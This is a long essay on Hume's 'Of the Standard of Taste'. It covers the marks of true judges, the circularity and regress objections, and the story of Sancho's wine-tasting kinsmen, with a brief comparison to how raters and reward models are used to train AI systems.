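# Hume's True Judges and the Problem of Identifying Ideal Critics

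## Hume's question and his answer

David Hume (1711–1776) was a Scottish philosopher who thought that people feel beauty rather than deduce it. In his 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*, he asked whether one person's taste can still be better than another's, and he thought it could. He argued that some critics, whom he called true judges, respond to works of art better than other people do, and that where these critics agree, their verdict is the standard. Later writers often call them "ideal critics", a phrase that Hume never used, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*. Much of the large literature on the essay concerns how anyone could tell who the true judges are.

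Hume wrote "Of the Standard of Taste" to complete a book. He had planned a volume of four dissertations, one of them on geometry, until Lord Stanhope persuaded him that the geometry essay was either faulty or unclear. The publisher thought the other three too short to sell alone, so Hume sent him two essays on suicide and the immortality of the soul, both scandalous for the time. He changed his mind after they had been printed. "I wrote a new Essay on the Standard of Taste to supply their place", he explained in a letter that Hume Texts Online's *Four Dissertations* reproduces. Over the next twenty years he made nearly two hundred corrections, mostly to the punctuation, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he never altered the argument. Though the essay was a late replacement, Kwok (2014) argues in *Reading Hume's 'Of the standard of taste'* that Hume wrote it to match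 the theoretical pieces around it, and that it belongs with his general account of human nature.

### The problem

People disagree about taste more than their language suggests. Hume observes that all English speakers praise elegance and simplicity in writing and condemn affectation and coldness, because those words carry praise and blame. This agreement does little to settle disputes about particular poems, where critics turn out to mean different things by "elegance." He thinks the opposite happens in the sciences, where disputants explain their terms and find that they had agreed.

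Hume wants "a rule, by which the various sentiments of men may be reconciled", or at least "a decision, afforded, confirming one sentiment, and condemning another". Readers could use a rule to check a poem themselves, but a decision requires someone with the standing to give it, which immediately raises the question of who has that standing. Hume discusses rules first and ends with a decision. *Not Circular* (Windsor 2023) calls the choice between the two perhaps the central interpretive problem of the essay.

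The obstacle to either is an argument that no standard of taste is possible, which starts by distinguishing judgment from sentiment. A judgment here is a belief about a matter of fact, so if a thousand people hold different opinions about the same fact, only one of them can be right. A sentiment is a feeling of pleasure or displeasure that refers to nothing beyond itself. Someone who enjoys a poem really does enjoy it, and there is nothing further for them to be wrong about, so a thousand different sentiments about one poem can all be right. Similarly, the same food may taste sweet to one person and bitter to another, depending on the state of their palates, and it would be pointless to ask which taste is the real one. On this view, beauty exists only in the mind that contemplates the object, and people should be content with their own sentiments and not try to regulate anyone else's.

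Hume attributes this view to "a species of philosophy" and remarks that common sense for once supports it, in the proverb that there is no disputing about tastes. He can't simply dismiss the view, though, because he shares its premise about sentiment. In his moral philosophy, too, feeling is the source of value.

But hardly anyone lives by the proverb. Hume compares John Milton, the author of *Paradise Lost*, with John Ogilby, a seventeenth-century translator whose verse was already widely mocked by Hume's day. He says that calling the two equal in genius would seem as extravagant as claiming that a molehill is as high as the peak of Tenerife. Hume concedes that some people may prefer Ogilby, but says that nobody pays attention to them. He treats it as equally obvious that the essayist Joseph Addison outranks John Bunyan, the author of *The Pilgrim's Progress*, though many readers today would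 reverse that order. This is a reason to distrust Hume's confidence in particular rankings, but it does less to weaken his general point, because those readers still rank one writer above the other.

Hume limits the example of Ogilby and Milton to works that are far apart in quality. Where two works seem close, he says, people readily accept that tastes are equal, so the example doesn't help in comparing Milton with Virgil. It also shows only that people dismiss some tastes, not whether they are justified in doing so. And if sentiment is never false, the reader who prefers Ogilby has made no false claim. Hume therefore needs to explain how one sentiment can be worse than another without being false.

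### The argument

Hume begins by saying that the rules of composition come from experience rather than pure reasoning. They are generalisations about what has pleased people in all countries and ages. He gives few examples, but Windsor finds one in Hume's earlier writing on morals: a painter or sculptor should balance the figures, because an unbalanced figure suggests falling, harm and pain.

Such rules are based on what gives pleasure and can be overturned by it. The Italian poet Ariosto tells incoherent stories, interrupts them constantly and mixes the serious with the comic, yet readers enjoy him. According to Hume, they enjoy the force and clarity of his expression enough to forgive the rest. Hume says that if readers enjoyed the interruptions themselves, the interruptions would not be faults, and critics would have to give up the rule against them. Windsor doubts that this is enough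 reason for Hume not to make the rules his standard, since the verdicts of critics can also be corrected. He finds no clear statement in Hume's essay of why critics should rank above rules.

Hume gives lasting admiration more weight than any one reader's response because he thinks of reading a poem as something like a delicate experiment on oneself. It needs a suitable time and place, a calm mind and proper attention, and a small disturbance in any of these can spoil the result. A single reading is therefore weak evidence about the poem. Centuries of readings are much better evidence, because the disturbances differ from reader to reader while the poem stays the same. Homer pleased audiences in Athens and Rome, and two thousand years later, in Hume's day, readers in Paris and London still admired him despite every change of religion, government and language. A bad poet with powerful friends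 may be popular for a time, but his reputation fades when foreigners or later generations examine his work. Later scholars call this the test of time.

Hume infers from the lasting success of such works that the human mind is built so that certain qualities are suited to please it and others to displease it. This is a claim about causes, so he can make it and still hold that beauty is in the mind. Similarly, sugar has no sweetness apart from the people who taste it, but something in sugar reliably makes them taste sweetness.

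Hume argues that when some people fail to admire Homer, or anything else with qualities of this kind, the fault usually lies in the perceiver. A man with a fever does not claim to judge flavours, and a man with jaundice does not claim to judge colours. We call the colour an object shows to a healthy eye in daylight its true colour, even if, as Hume believed, colour exists only in the senses. Beauty can have a standard in the same way. If people in a sound state largely agree in what they feel, their sentiment sets the standard. The admirer of Ogilby has a real feeling, but his perception is at fault in much the same way as the feverish man's.

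This does give Hume a sentiment that is worse without being false. But the step from "this work leaves him cold" to "he has a defect" is questionable, because the man may simply be built differently. Hume's evidence for a common human constitution is a fairly small number of works that have been admired for a very long time, and he states the agreement of sound perceivers as a condition ("if" they agree) before he relies on it. The comparison with illness also helps him more than it should, since a doctor can diagnose jaundice from the yellow skin without asking the patient about colours. Hume needs a similar way to tell that someone's taste is sound without relying on whether he likes the right poems.

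### The five marks and the joint verdict

His equivalent is a description of the person who is free of the usual defects. "Strong sense, united to delicate sentiment, improved by practice, perfected by comparison," Hume writes, "and cleared of all prejudice, can alone entitle critics to this valuable character". These are the five marks of a true judge:

- Strong sense, which he also calls good sense, is the ability to grasp how the parts of a work fit together and whether the work serves its purpose. He takes the purpose of oratory to be persuasion, for instance, and that of history to be instruction.
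- Delicacy is the capacity to notice and respond to small or mixed qualities that other people miss. Hume explains it with a story about two wine tasters who detect a trace of iron and a trace of leather in a cask.
- Practice is long experience of a particular art. It includes going back to the same work several times, since a first reading is hurried and confused.
- Comparison is acquaintance with many works of different kinds and degrees of merit. Someone who has seen only crude paintings will admire a crude painting.
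- Freedom from prejudice means setting aside friendship, rivalry and the habits of one's own time. It asks for some imagination as well, because the critic of an ancient speech has to put himself in the position of the audience that the orator was addressing.

Windsor points out that delicacy is the only quality on this list that belongs to taste itself. Practice and comparison are things a critic does to improve his taste, and good sense and freedom from prejudice are general virtues of the understanding that taste often needs. Because the five differ in kind, it would be surprising if one test could detect them all.

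Hume thinks most people fall short on at least one mark, so true judges are rare even in the most cultivated ages. The joint verdict of such critics is "the true standard of taste and beauty". His remarks on temperament suggest why a single judge would not be enough. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being mistaken at any age. One critic cares most about correctness, while another will pardon twenty blemishes for one splendid passage. People also respond more warmly to the manners of their own country and period. Hume calls these preferences innocent and says that no standard can decide between them. So the joint verdict should condemn the preference for Ogilby over Milton but have no bearing on whether Ovid is better than Horace.

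Scholars disagree about what Hume's true judges are. On one reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to James Shelley and Timothy Costelloe, they are perfect evaluators who never disagree. Others take them to be very good real critics, with the leanings that real people have. A search for true judges would find none on the first reading, and on the second it may find critics who fail to reach a joint verdict.

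Hume then asks where these critics are and how one distinguishes them from pretenders. He admits that this question is "embarrassing" and seems to return the reader to the original uncertainty, but he replies that it is at least a question of fact. It may be hard to establish whether a given person has good sense, a delicate imagination and no prejudice, but people can argue about it with evidence, as they do about other disputed facts, and Hume thinks everyone agrees that such a character is worth having. He says it is enough for his purpose to have shown that "the taste of all individuals is not upon an equal footing", and that some people deserve a preference over others, however difficult it may be to say which.

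A reader could accept Hume's whole account of true judges and still be unable to name one. This may be fine for Hume's purpose, which is to refute the claim that all tastes are equal. But anyone who wants to use his standard needs more, in particular an answer to what commentators call the circularity charge, that Hume defines good art by the approval of true judges and true judges by their approval of good art.

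Developers of AI systems now face a practical version of the question. They pay raters to compare or score the texts and images that a system produces. They then train a reward model to predict which output raters would prefer, and use its predictions to train another model. To check raters, developers can use gold judgments, which are answers that designers, experts or a consensus have fixed in advance. Expert answers can also be used to train the reward model directly. *AesRM* (2026) describes a reward model for video that earns a point in training for each of three aesthetic ratings that matches an expert's. Some of this work cites Hume. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) cites his joint verdict in support of a model that learns to pick the better of two research papers, although the model learns from community signals such as citations. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026) goes further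 and treats training on the preferences of thousands of raters as a way to aggregate the judgments of many "true judges", each of them "presumably an expert in the domain". Hume's question still applies here, because someone would have to check that the raters are experts.

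## The charge of circularity and the charge of regress

The circularity charge is much younger than Hume's essay. Windsor traces it to an article of 1938, "Observations on Hume's Theory of Taste", in which S. G. Brown accused Hume of an "elementary logical fallacy". By 1984 one scholar was calling it a "notorious circle" and another a "traditional line of attack". Most discussion now starts from Peter Kivy's *Hume's Standard of Taste* (1967), which Babette Babich (2019) reprinted in the collection *Reading David Hume's "Of the Standard of Taste"*. Kivy sets out the apparent circle in three steps:

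1. A work of art is good if good critics approve it.
2. A critic is good if he has the five marks.
3. A critic has the five marks if he approves good works.

Kivy reaches the third step, which Hume does not state outright, by asking how anyone could tell that a critic has the marks. One tempting answer is to check whether the critic approves of good works.

Windsor points out that circularity is not strictly a logical fallacy, since an argument that assumes its own conclusion is still valid. But such an argument gives anyone who doubts the conclusion no reason to accept it. Suppose a reader who prefers Ogilby to Milton asks why he should think himself wrong, and is told that the true judges prefer Milton. When he asks how anyone knows who the true judges are, he is told that they prefer poets like Milton. Both answers may be true, but together they give him no reason to think he is wrong.

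### Which marks depend on good works

Kivy thinks that, of Hume's criteria for a true judge, only practice and comparison have to be applied by reference to good works. Hume describes practice as "the frequent survey or contemplation of a particular species of beauty", and comparison as setting different degrees of excellence side by side. So one would already have to know which works are beautiful to check whether critics have practised, and which are excellent to check whether they have compared properly.

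Kivy treats the other marks differently because people need them outside criticism. A magistrate should be free of prejudice, and nearly everyone needs good sense. Kivy observes that fools seldom make good critics, and people can recognise a fool without reading his reviews. He thinks people can also recognise delicacy from a person's emotional sensitivity in ordinary life.

So Kivy thinks the circle is broken for delicacy, good sense and freedom from prejudice. This only partly helps Hume, because he requires all five marks together. Someone who could check only these three could rule out anyone who lacked one of them, but could not show that the rest were true judges.

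Stephanie Ross, in a review of *Reading David Hume's "Of the Standard of Taste"*, argues that Hume's theory needs practice and comparison, since critics have to return to a work, and move between it and related works, to classify it correctly. She would rather repair these two marks than drop them from the list. Critics can compare works by the same artist, from the same school or on the same subject, and an observer can verify that they have done so without knowing whether any of the works is good.

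Windsor agrees that practice and comparison only require enough works of enough kinds. He thinks, as Noël Carroll had argued before him, that Kivy was instead too lenient about delicacy. Hume calls delicacy a "quick and acute perception of beauty and deformity", and it is hard to see how anyone could test for that without already knowing what is beautiful. If Ross and Windsor are right, Kivy misidentified the source of the circularity, but Hume still has to answer the charge.

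### Two camps of critics

A small example shows how much a circle of this kind leaves open. Six critics review six works. Critics 1, 2 and 3 approve works A, B and C and nothing else. Critics 4, 5 and 6 approve works D, E and F and nothing else. Nobody knows which works are good or which critics are true judges, but everyone accepts two definitions:

- A work is good if, and only if, more than half of the true judges approve it.
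- A critic is a true judge if, and only if, he approves more than half of the good works.

One can test any guess about who the true judges are by determining which works would then be good under the definitions, and checking whether those works identify the same judges.

| Guess at the true judges | Works that most of them approve | Critics who approve most of those works | Same judges again? |
|---|---|---|---|
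| 1, 2, 3 | A, B, C | 1, 2, 3 | Yes |
| 4, 5, 6 | D, E, F | 4, 5, 6 | Yes |
| nobody | none | nobody | Yes |
| all six | none | nobody | No |
| 1, 2, 4 | A, B, C | 1, 2, 3 | No |

Both camps satisfy the definitions. So does the case with no true judges. If there are no true judges, no work has the approval of more than half of them, so no work is good. Then no critic approves more than half of the good works, so no critic is a true judge. This case is awkward for Hume because it is roughly the position he set out to refute. A sceptic who says that there is no standard of taste can accept both definitions and still hold that view.

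Of the 64 possible guesses, counting the empty one, only these three reproduce themselves. Suppose a newspaper appoints some of the six critics as a panel, treats the works that most of the panel approve as good, and then replaces the panel with whichever critics approve most of those works. In 22 of the 64 possible panels, the first camp starts with more members, and the newspaper ends up with critics 1, 2 and 3. In another 22, it ends up with critics 4, 5 and 6. In the remaining 20, the camps start with equal numbers, no work gets more than half of the votes, and the newspaper ends up with an empty panel. The newspaper could truthfully report that its critics approve good works and that good works are the ones its critics approve, but the result would still depend entirely on whom it happened to appoint first.

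Suppose we also know, from some outside source, that A is good. Critics 4, 5 and 6 do not approve A, so they can't be the true judges. A could not be good if there were no true judges, so critics 1, 2 and 3 must be the true judges. From this one fact about A, it therefore follows that B and C are also good and that D, E and F are not.

The fact has to be about a work on which the camps disagree. If critics 4, 5 and 6 also liked A, then its being good would be consistent with either camp being the true judges, and also with all six being true judges who agree only on A. Knowing that critic 1 is a true judge would also select the first camp. But knowing only that critics 4, 5 and 6 are *not* true judges leaves open whether the others are or nobody is. This matters because much of what Hume offers is a list of defects, and finding prejudice or carelessness in some critics does not show that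 the rest set a standard.

Real critics agree far more than these six do, and the overlap may help Hume a little. In the version where everyone likes A, A counts as good on every consistent answer except the one with no judges. Anyone who grants that there is some standard can therefore be fairly confident that the works all parties admire are good. But people want a standard for the disputed works, and the definitions alone don't help with those.

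### Judges nobody can find

People who make the circularity charge often confuse a circle in the definition of good art with a circle in the search for judges. If "good work" and "true judge" are defined only in terms of each other, there is no fact about which camp is right, so there is nothing to discover. But if something else makes critics 1, 2 and 3 the true judges, such as their having the five marks, then there is a fact, and A, B and C are good because these critics approve them. We couldn't learn this fact from the list of approvals, which is the same in both cases.

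Jeffrey Wieand (1984) defends Hume this way in *Hume's Two Standards of Taste*. As Windsor quotes him, the verdicts of true judges might make some things beautiful "even though we have no good way of identifying these judges". On this view, the circularity limits what people can know but doesn't undermine the standard itself. The defence does require the marks of a true judge to consist in something more than approving good works. Otherwise neither of the two camps has a better claim to be the true judges, and there is no hidden fact about which camp is right.

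Wieand admits that such a standard would be useless in practice. Commentators who take true judges to be ideals accept this, but it is harder for Wieand to accept, since he thinks the rules of art are Hume's real standard and the verdicts of true judges are a good guide to those rules. Windsor replies that people cannot be a guide to anything if nobody knows who they are.

Windsor's more important reply is that we have no reason to believe in a standard nobody can locate. He draws on Hume's own theory of knowledge, in which an idea has meaning only if it derives from an impression, something a person has sensed or felt. He concludes that the question of whether true judges exist reduces to whether, and how, anyone can identify them.

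This is too strong as a general principle. People often have good evidence that someone of a certain kind exists without being able to identify that person. A teacher who receives two word-for-word identical exam scripts knows that a pupil copied, though she may never find out which one. But the scripts are her evidence, and Hume would need comparable evidence that one group of critics responds better than another. In the two-camp example, the approvals don't provide it, because they fit equally well with there being no true judges. So Windsor seems right about the situation Wieand describes. Evidence that true judges exist would have to come from something other than who likes what, and anyone who had it would probably be partway to identifying them.

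### The regress

Hume thought he had evidence of this kind because he held that whether a person has good sense is a question of fact. Kivy does his best to break the circle, but he thinks Hume is wrong on this point.

He imagines that Smith likes a poem and Jones does not. Smith appeals to a critic who praised it, and Jones replies that the critic lacks good sense. For Hume this is progress, because the dispute is now about a fact. Kivy answers that saying someone has good sense both describes him and approves of him, so Smith and Jones have moved their disagreement about value from the poem to the critic.

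Kivy borrows C. L. Stevenson's distinction between disagreement in belief, about what the facts are, and disagreement in attitude, where one person favours what the other opposes. Hume wants to turn disagreement in attitude towards the poem into disagreement in belief about the critic. Kivy objects that the disagreement about the critic also involves attitude. Smith might point out that the critic followed a tangled plot and spotted two contradictions in it. Jones can accept all this and still deny that it shows good sense, because he thinks a sensible reader of poetry ignores contradictions. They would then need someone qualified to say what good sense is, and they could disagree about that person too.

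One independent fact about a work of art could therefore answer the circularity charge, because the circular reasoning keeps returning to the works. Such a fact would not answer the regress charge, because each fact offered about a judge contains a new value judgment that must be settled before the reasoning can return to the works.

The charge is harder to dismiss because Hume himself warns that people agree in praising elegance only because the word carries praise. Christopher MacLachlan, in another essay in Babich's collection, thinks that Hume later forgets this warning or deliberately ignores it. When Hume asks where true judges are to be found, he falls back on a general description that everybody will applaud, and MacLachlan accuses him of committing the fault he had condemned. People may likewise agree in praising good sense and freedom from prejudice only because those terms carry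 praise.

Kivy does not think the regress ruins the essay. He argues that Hume never promised that agreement about facts would produce agreement about beauty, and notes that Hume admits some differences of taste are blameless and cannot be settled. An early reviewer, writing in the *Critical Review* in March 1757, complained that Hume "only leaves us in the same uncertainty as he found us". Kivy suggests that Hume could have answered with Aristotle's remark that an educated person asks only for as much exactness as the subject allows. That answer is reasonable, but it does not resolve the dispute between Smith and Jones, who disagree about whether a critic is qualified to judge at all. The blameless differences Hume describes are between readers who are both qualified.

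Windsor has a more direct reply. He grants that each mark has a descriptive and an evaluative side, but says that we can identify it from the descriptive side alone. We can find out whether someone has good sense without showing that good sense is a virtue. Similarly, "good eyesight" expresses approval, but an optician can measure it with a letter chart without considering whether it is worth having. Windsor thinks that we can test good sense and freedom from prejudice against matters of fact in a similar way, and establish practice and comparison by looking at what a critic has read or seen. For delicacy, he appeals to works that people have long admired.

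This answers Kivy's example if Smith and Jones will agree on the chart. For some kinds of good sense they surely would. If a critic says that a speech failed to persuade its audience, they can look up the vote. Agreement is harder to reach about poetry. Good sense, for Hume, includes seeing whether a work achieves its purpose, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks the main purpose of poetry is to please. To check whether a critic is right that a poem achieves its purpose, Smith and Jones would have to know whom it ought to please, which is what the dispute was about. Windsor's reply therefore works for general intelligence, but less clearly for the part of good sense most relevant to poems.

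### Why these five marks?

Even if the reply works completely, and anyone can establish as a fact which critics have all five marks, Jones may still ask why their feelings should count for more than his. Nick Zangwill raises this problem in "Hume, Taste, and Teleology", a chapter of *The Metaphysics of Beauty* (2001). As Windsor reports it, the question is how we can know that these are good qualities for a critic unless we have "a prior grasp of the normativity of aesthetic judgement". Normativity here means that some judgments are better than others and that people ought to prefer the better ones.

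The philosophy blog Aesthetics for Birds places Zangwill on the cognitivist side of the debate about taste. Cognitivists hold that judgments of beauty are beliefs, which can be true or false. They have an easy answer to Jones. A ship's crew wants a lookout with good eyesight because the rocks are there whether or not he sees them, and if beauty were there in the same way, we would want critics who were good at detecting it. Hume cannot give this answer because he puts beauty in the mind. He can say that a delicate critic notices more of what is in a poem, but he still has to explain why the feeling that follows from noticing more should have authority over the one that follows from noticing less.

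Hume answers that, as a matter of fact, some critics "will be acknowledged by universal sentiment to have a preference above others". This at least stops the regress, since it relies on what people generally feel rather than on a further judge. But Hume's whole case then depends on whether people do feel this way, and Windsor doubts that they all do.

Windsor suggests that the five marks may not be enough, because a critic sometimes needs courage to champion a work that everyone else despises, as Víctor Durà-Vilà has argued. Some of the marks may also be unnecessary, at least for some arts. People may appreciate certain kinds of dance music best when they are too intoxicated to have much sense. The art critic Clement Greenberg was famous for reaching his verdicts without the repeated study that Hume calls practice. Windsor also wonders whether the best judge of a work has set aside the habits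 of his own time and country, or shares the author's habits and is disposed to enjoy that kind of work.

None of these examples is decisive. Greenberg had looked at a great many other paintings, so he hardly lacked experience, and Hume could treat dance music as a special case. Together, though, the examples make it doubtful that one list suits every art, and Windsor suggests giving up the search for one. He proposes that there are many aesthetic "worlds", each based on its members' shared feelings and each with its own standard for what makes a good critic.

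This is more believable than a universal list, but it weakens Hume's conclusion. If critics 1, 2 and 3 belong to one world and critics 4, 5 and 6 to another, both groups may be right. That is sensible for baroque painting and cubism, but less acceptable if Ogilby's admirers can avoid correction by sharing their feelings with one another and calling themselves a world. Windsor would need some limit on what counts as a world, and it is not obvious how he could set one without ranking tastes again.

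### What would break the circle

The two-camp example shows that any escape from the circle requires a fact that does not depend on which camp is right. A test of works that does not use the judges could provide one, since we could then know that A is good before knowing anything about critic 1. Windsor looks for this in the lasting admiration of works like Homer's. James Noxon instead accepts the circle as a description of how works and critics actually acquire their reputations. Anyone who can identify good works by an independent test may wonder, as Carroll does, why the judges are needed.

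Alternatively, the fact could come from a test of the judges that does not use anyone's taste. Kivy hoped that good sense, delicacy and freedom from prejudice could be tested this way. Such a test has to detect the mark without checking whether the critic likes the right works, and it has to measure something that both sides already accept as a strength in a critic, or Zangwill's question arises again. Hume's story of the two wine tasters looks like such a test, because whether there is iron and leather in the cask does not depend on what anyone thinks of the wine.

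## Delicacy and the story of Sancho's kinsmen

Hume takes the story from Cervantes's *Don Quixote*. Sancho Panza boasts to another squire that good judgment in wine runs in his family. Two of his kinsmen were once asked for their opinion of a hogshead, a large cask, of wine that people expected to be excellent because it was old and of a good vintage. One tasted it, thought it over and pronounced it good, apart from a slight taste of leather. The other took the same care and also approved, apart from a taste of iron that he could easily make out. Everyone laughed at them both. But when the cask was emptied, an old key on a leather thong lay at the bottom.

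In the novel (Part II, chapter 13), one man touches the wine with the tip of his tongue and the other only sniffs it. In Hume's version, both men drink and deliberate. MacLachlan (1986), in *Hume and the Standard of Taste*, lists this among several changes Hume made. Hume also adds the laughter and turns a little key into an old one. He probably did not get the old key from a bad translation, since MacLachlan notes in Babich's reprint of the article that English translators of the period correctly wrote "little".

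MacLachlan thinks Hume changed Cervantes's story for a reason. Cervantes enjoys the kinsmen's sensitivity for its own sake, while Hume wants to know how their taste relates to everyone else's, so he makes the tasting more ordinary and the disagreement sharper.

Another difference, more important for Hume's argument, is that Cervantes's tasters are asked whether the wine is good or bad but answer only that it tastes of iron and of leather. The owner insists that the cask is clean and that nobody has added anything. They disagree about what is in the cask, and the key settles that. Hume's tasters also judge that the wine is good but that the leather or the iron counts against it, and the key can't settle whether that verdict is right. Cervantes even has the owner sell the wine before anyone finds the key, and he mentions no complaints from the buyers.

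### Two readings of delicacy

Hume says that a person has delicacy of taste when his organs are "so fine, as to allow nothing to escape them" and "so exact as to perceive every ingredient in the composition". Delicacy therefore requires both sensing what is faint and separating what is mixed. This makes strong flavours a poor test of a palate. It is better to have the taster pick out each ingredient in a mixture that contains only a little of each.

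By this definition, neither kinsman is perfectly delicate, because one tasted only the leather and the other only the iron. But both are more delicate than the people who laughed at them, which is enough to support Hume's claim that tastes are unequal.

Hume applies the same definition to what he calls mental taste, the kind that responds to poems and paintings, but the definition is harder to interpret there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unclear what his "delicacy of imagination" is or how it helps a critic reach a more settled view of a work.

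According to Windsor, most commentators read delicacy as fine perception. Paul Guyer calls it "perfection of perceptual discrimination", and Peter Jones, Stephanie Ross and James Shelley take a similar view. If they are right, anyone can check a critic's delicacy by examining the object closely and comparing it with the critic's report. This doesn't require knowing whether the work is good, so the circularity doesn't arise.

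Windsor objects that most of the "ingredients" of a work of art are not in it the way a key is in a cask. A reader of a poem sees marks on a page, and the characters, images and moods exist only once he has imagined them. Windsor thinks something similar happens in music, and cites a passage in Hume's earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* about a musician whose ear grows more delicate every day, until he has a notion of a perfect octave without knowing where he got it. The musician hears the octave in the work as well as the separate sounds that make it up. For the most part, then, delicate taste means delicate imagination. Windsor names Dabney Townsend and Theodore Gracyk as among the few other commentators who have recognised this.

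This seems right about what critics do, but it doesn't follow that nobody can check them. In an octave, for example, the upper note vibrates twice as fast as the lower one, and an instrument can measure that. One of Windsor's own examples is Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus*, in which a disciple throws out his arms and his far hand is too large. The canvas holds only patches of paint, so a viewer has to imagine an arm reaching back into the room before the hand can look too large for its distance. He can then confirm the mistake with a ruler and some knowledge of perspective.

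Irony in a poem is different, because a reader who hears it can point only to words that a reader who misses it has already read. The second reader may come to hear it once someone points it out, and Hume says that many people can relish a fine stroke only with such help. But he may also be talked into hearing something that isn't there. So the perceptual reading gives a usable test for some qualities of some works, and the test gets weaker the more a quality depends on the reader.

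Another problem with the perceptual reading is that it leaves out feeling, which Hume includes in delicacy. He denies delicacy to anyone who feels no "sensible delight or uneasiness" at small amounts of a pleasing or displeasing quality. On the perceptual reading, a chemist who can detect the faintest trace of leather in any wine but doesn't care whether it is there has perfect delicacy, even though he lacks the feeling Hume requires.

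### What the key leaves open

The chemist's indifference points to a gap in the story. The key proves that the kinsmen tasted leather, but not that leather makes the wine worse. Windsor says that nothing in the parable connects the taste of leather and iron with a judgment of the wine's quality.

Suppose three people drink from the cask. Anna and Ben both taste the leather, but Anna enjoys the wine less for it, while Ben enjoys it more, as some drinkers of old red wine do today. Carl tastes no leather and enjoys the wine. When the key turns up, Carl has to admit that he missed something. But Anna and Ben already agreed that there was leather in the wine, so the key doesn't support either one's reaction over the other's.

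Many disputes about art look like the one between Anna and Ben. Two readers of Ariosto can both notice that he keeps interrupting his stories, yet one may be irritated and the other delighted. Being better at detecting such features would not help them resolve their disagreement.

The kinsmen and the people who mocked them also agree that the wine is good, and differ only over a small reservation. Windsor makes good use of this, since he thinks that approving of a masterpiece shows very little about a critic when nearly everybody approves of it. A critic shows superior appreciation by picking out particular qualities that other people miss. But because everyone in the story agrees that the wine is good, nobody in it resembles the reader who prefers Ogilby to Milton, whom Hume set out to correct.

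The story also doesn't suggest that delicacy makes people happier. The kinsmen presumably enjoyed the wine a little less than everyone else. Hume concedes that a very delicate palate can be "a great inconvenience both to a man himself and to his friends", but he says that a delicate taste for wit or beauty is always desirable because it is the source of the finest pleasures people can have. He gives no argument that these pleasures outweigh the annoyance of noticing every fault.

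### Delicacy of passion

Kivy suggests that people can recognise delicacy from someone's emotional life, which would make it unnecessary to look at wine or poems. In the essay that Babich reprinted, he concedes that "Of the Standard of Taste" seems to make delicacy a matter of distinguishing the aesthetic qualities of good art, which would lead back into the circle. He finds a way out in Hume's 1741 essay "Of the Delicacy of Taste and Passion". Hume thought there was "a very considerable connexion" between delicacy of taste and delicacy of passion, which is a strong emotional responsiveness to the events of ordinary life.

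Windsor has two objections, and he credits Noël Carroll with a similar criticism. He first points out that Hume advises people who suffer from delicate passions to develop a delicate taste, because the pleasures of art will compensate them for their sorrows. That advice would be pointless if emotional people already had delicate taste. This shows that someone can have delicate passions without delicate taste, but Kivy had allowed for exceptions, and an imperfect sign may still be useful, as many are in medicine.

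Windsor also objects that delicacy of passion and delicacy of taste are different kinds of thing. A person with delicate passions feels more than others do about a situation they have usually noticed too, while a person with delicate taste feels something different because he has noticed more. Being easily upset by bad news, for example, does not make someone better at detecting the taste of leather in wine.

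The contrast may be too neat. Some emotionally sensitive people notice more, such as a slight change in a friend's tone of voice, and that could well help them judge a novel. Ross and Guyer have both proposed adding emotional responsiveness and what they call imaginative fluency to Hume's list of marks. Windsor replies that delicacy already is a kind of imaginative fluency. Even so, the useful sign here would be how perceptive someone is about other people, not how strongly they feel.

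A more basic difficulty with Kivy's proposal is that nobody can learn that delicate passions usually go with delicate taste without first identifying some people with delicate taste by another method. Similarly, a doctor can trust a quick test for a disease only because somebody has compared it with a more reliable one. Hume's own evidence, as Kivy quotes it, is that women have more delicate passions than men and also a more delicate taste in dress, carriages and "the ordinary decencies of behaviour". Apart from what he assumes about women, Hume has to judge whose taste in dress is more delicate before he can report any connection, and Kivy wanted a sign that would make this kind of judgment unnecessary.

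### Rules in place of a key

Hume's own substitute for the key is the rules of art. To produce such rules, he says, "is like finding the key with the leathern thong". The comparison is puzzling at first, because a rule is not an object that anyone could find in a poem. It makes more sense once one sees how he would use a rule to silence a bad critic:

1. Show the critic a principle of art that people openly accept.
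2. Give him examples in which, by his own taste, he feels the effect that the principle describes.
3. Show that the same principle applies to the work in dispute, where he felt nothing.

The critic must then conclude that "the fault lies in himself". Hume relies here on the claim that people discover rules by observing what pleases or displeases when it appears "singly and in a high degree".

The kinsmen could have used this method on the people who laughed at them. They could have soaked a leather strap in a jug of wine for a week and offered it round. Anyone who pulled a face would have admitted that, to his own taste, leather spoils wine. If he then drank from the cask without complaint, and the key showed that there was leather in it, he could no longer say that he just had different preferences, because he would have disliked the leather if he could have tasted it.

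So the strap connects the leather with a judgment of the wine, which the key could not do. This works on Carl if he dislikes the taste, but not on Ben, who would enjoy it. I think this is the best part of Hume's discussion of delicacy, because the method can show someone that he missed a fault by appealing only to his own reactions. But relying on his reactions also limits what Hume can show, since the method has no force against people who notice the same quality and like it.

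Windsor points out that "must" is too strong even against Carl. A rule of art gives a reason to call something a blemish, but other considerations can defeat that reason, and both sides have to agree that the rule applies to the work. One problem is that many things that are unpleasant alone and in large amounts are pleasant in small amounts. Few people would drink a glass of cocktail bitters, but many like a few drops in a drink. Likewise, a man who hates the soaked strap might be right to enjoy a trace of leather.

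The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a rule drawn from the wine story might be that an aftertaste of iron or leather reduces the pleasure of an otherwise good wine. A person who knows this rule can predict how a wine is likely to affect drinkers, but knowing it will not make him feel the displeasure. Carl may accept the whole argument and still enjoy the wine. That is acceptable for Hume's purpose, because Hume wants Carl to admit that he lacks delicacy, and Hume does not promise to give it to him.

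MacLachlan is more suspicious of the comparison. He thinks Hume has reversed the story. Sancho's kinsmen were a minority whom the key proved right against a dull majority, whereas Hume's bad critic is a lone dissenter who gives way to a rule most people accept. If delicacy means that one person responds differently from the rest, MacLachlan argues, the rules work against it and impose uniformity. He also asks who "avowed" these principles, and how they came to be accepted. In the full essay in Babich's collection, he adds that the obvious counterpart of the key would be a physical feature of the work, which Hume conspicuously avoids offering. He suspects that Hume is being ironic, repeating a conventional argument while letting alert readers see that critics have nothing as conclusive as a key.

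MacLachlan is right that the majority and the minority have changed places. But Hume's method does not depend on which side has more people, because it requires the opponent to feel the principle at work in examples "from his own particular taste". A single delicate critic could use the method against a crowd, just as the kinsmen could have used the strap. Who avowed the principles is a harder question, and the answer depends on whether long-admired works are a sound source of rules.

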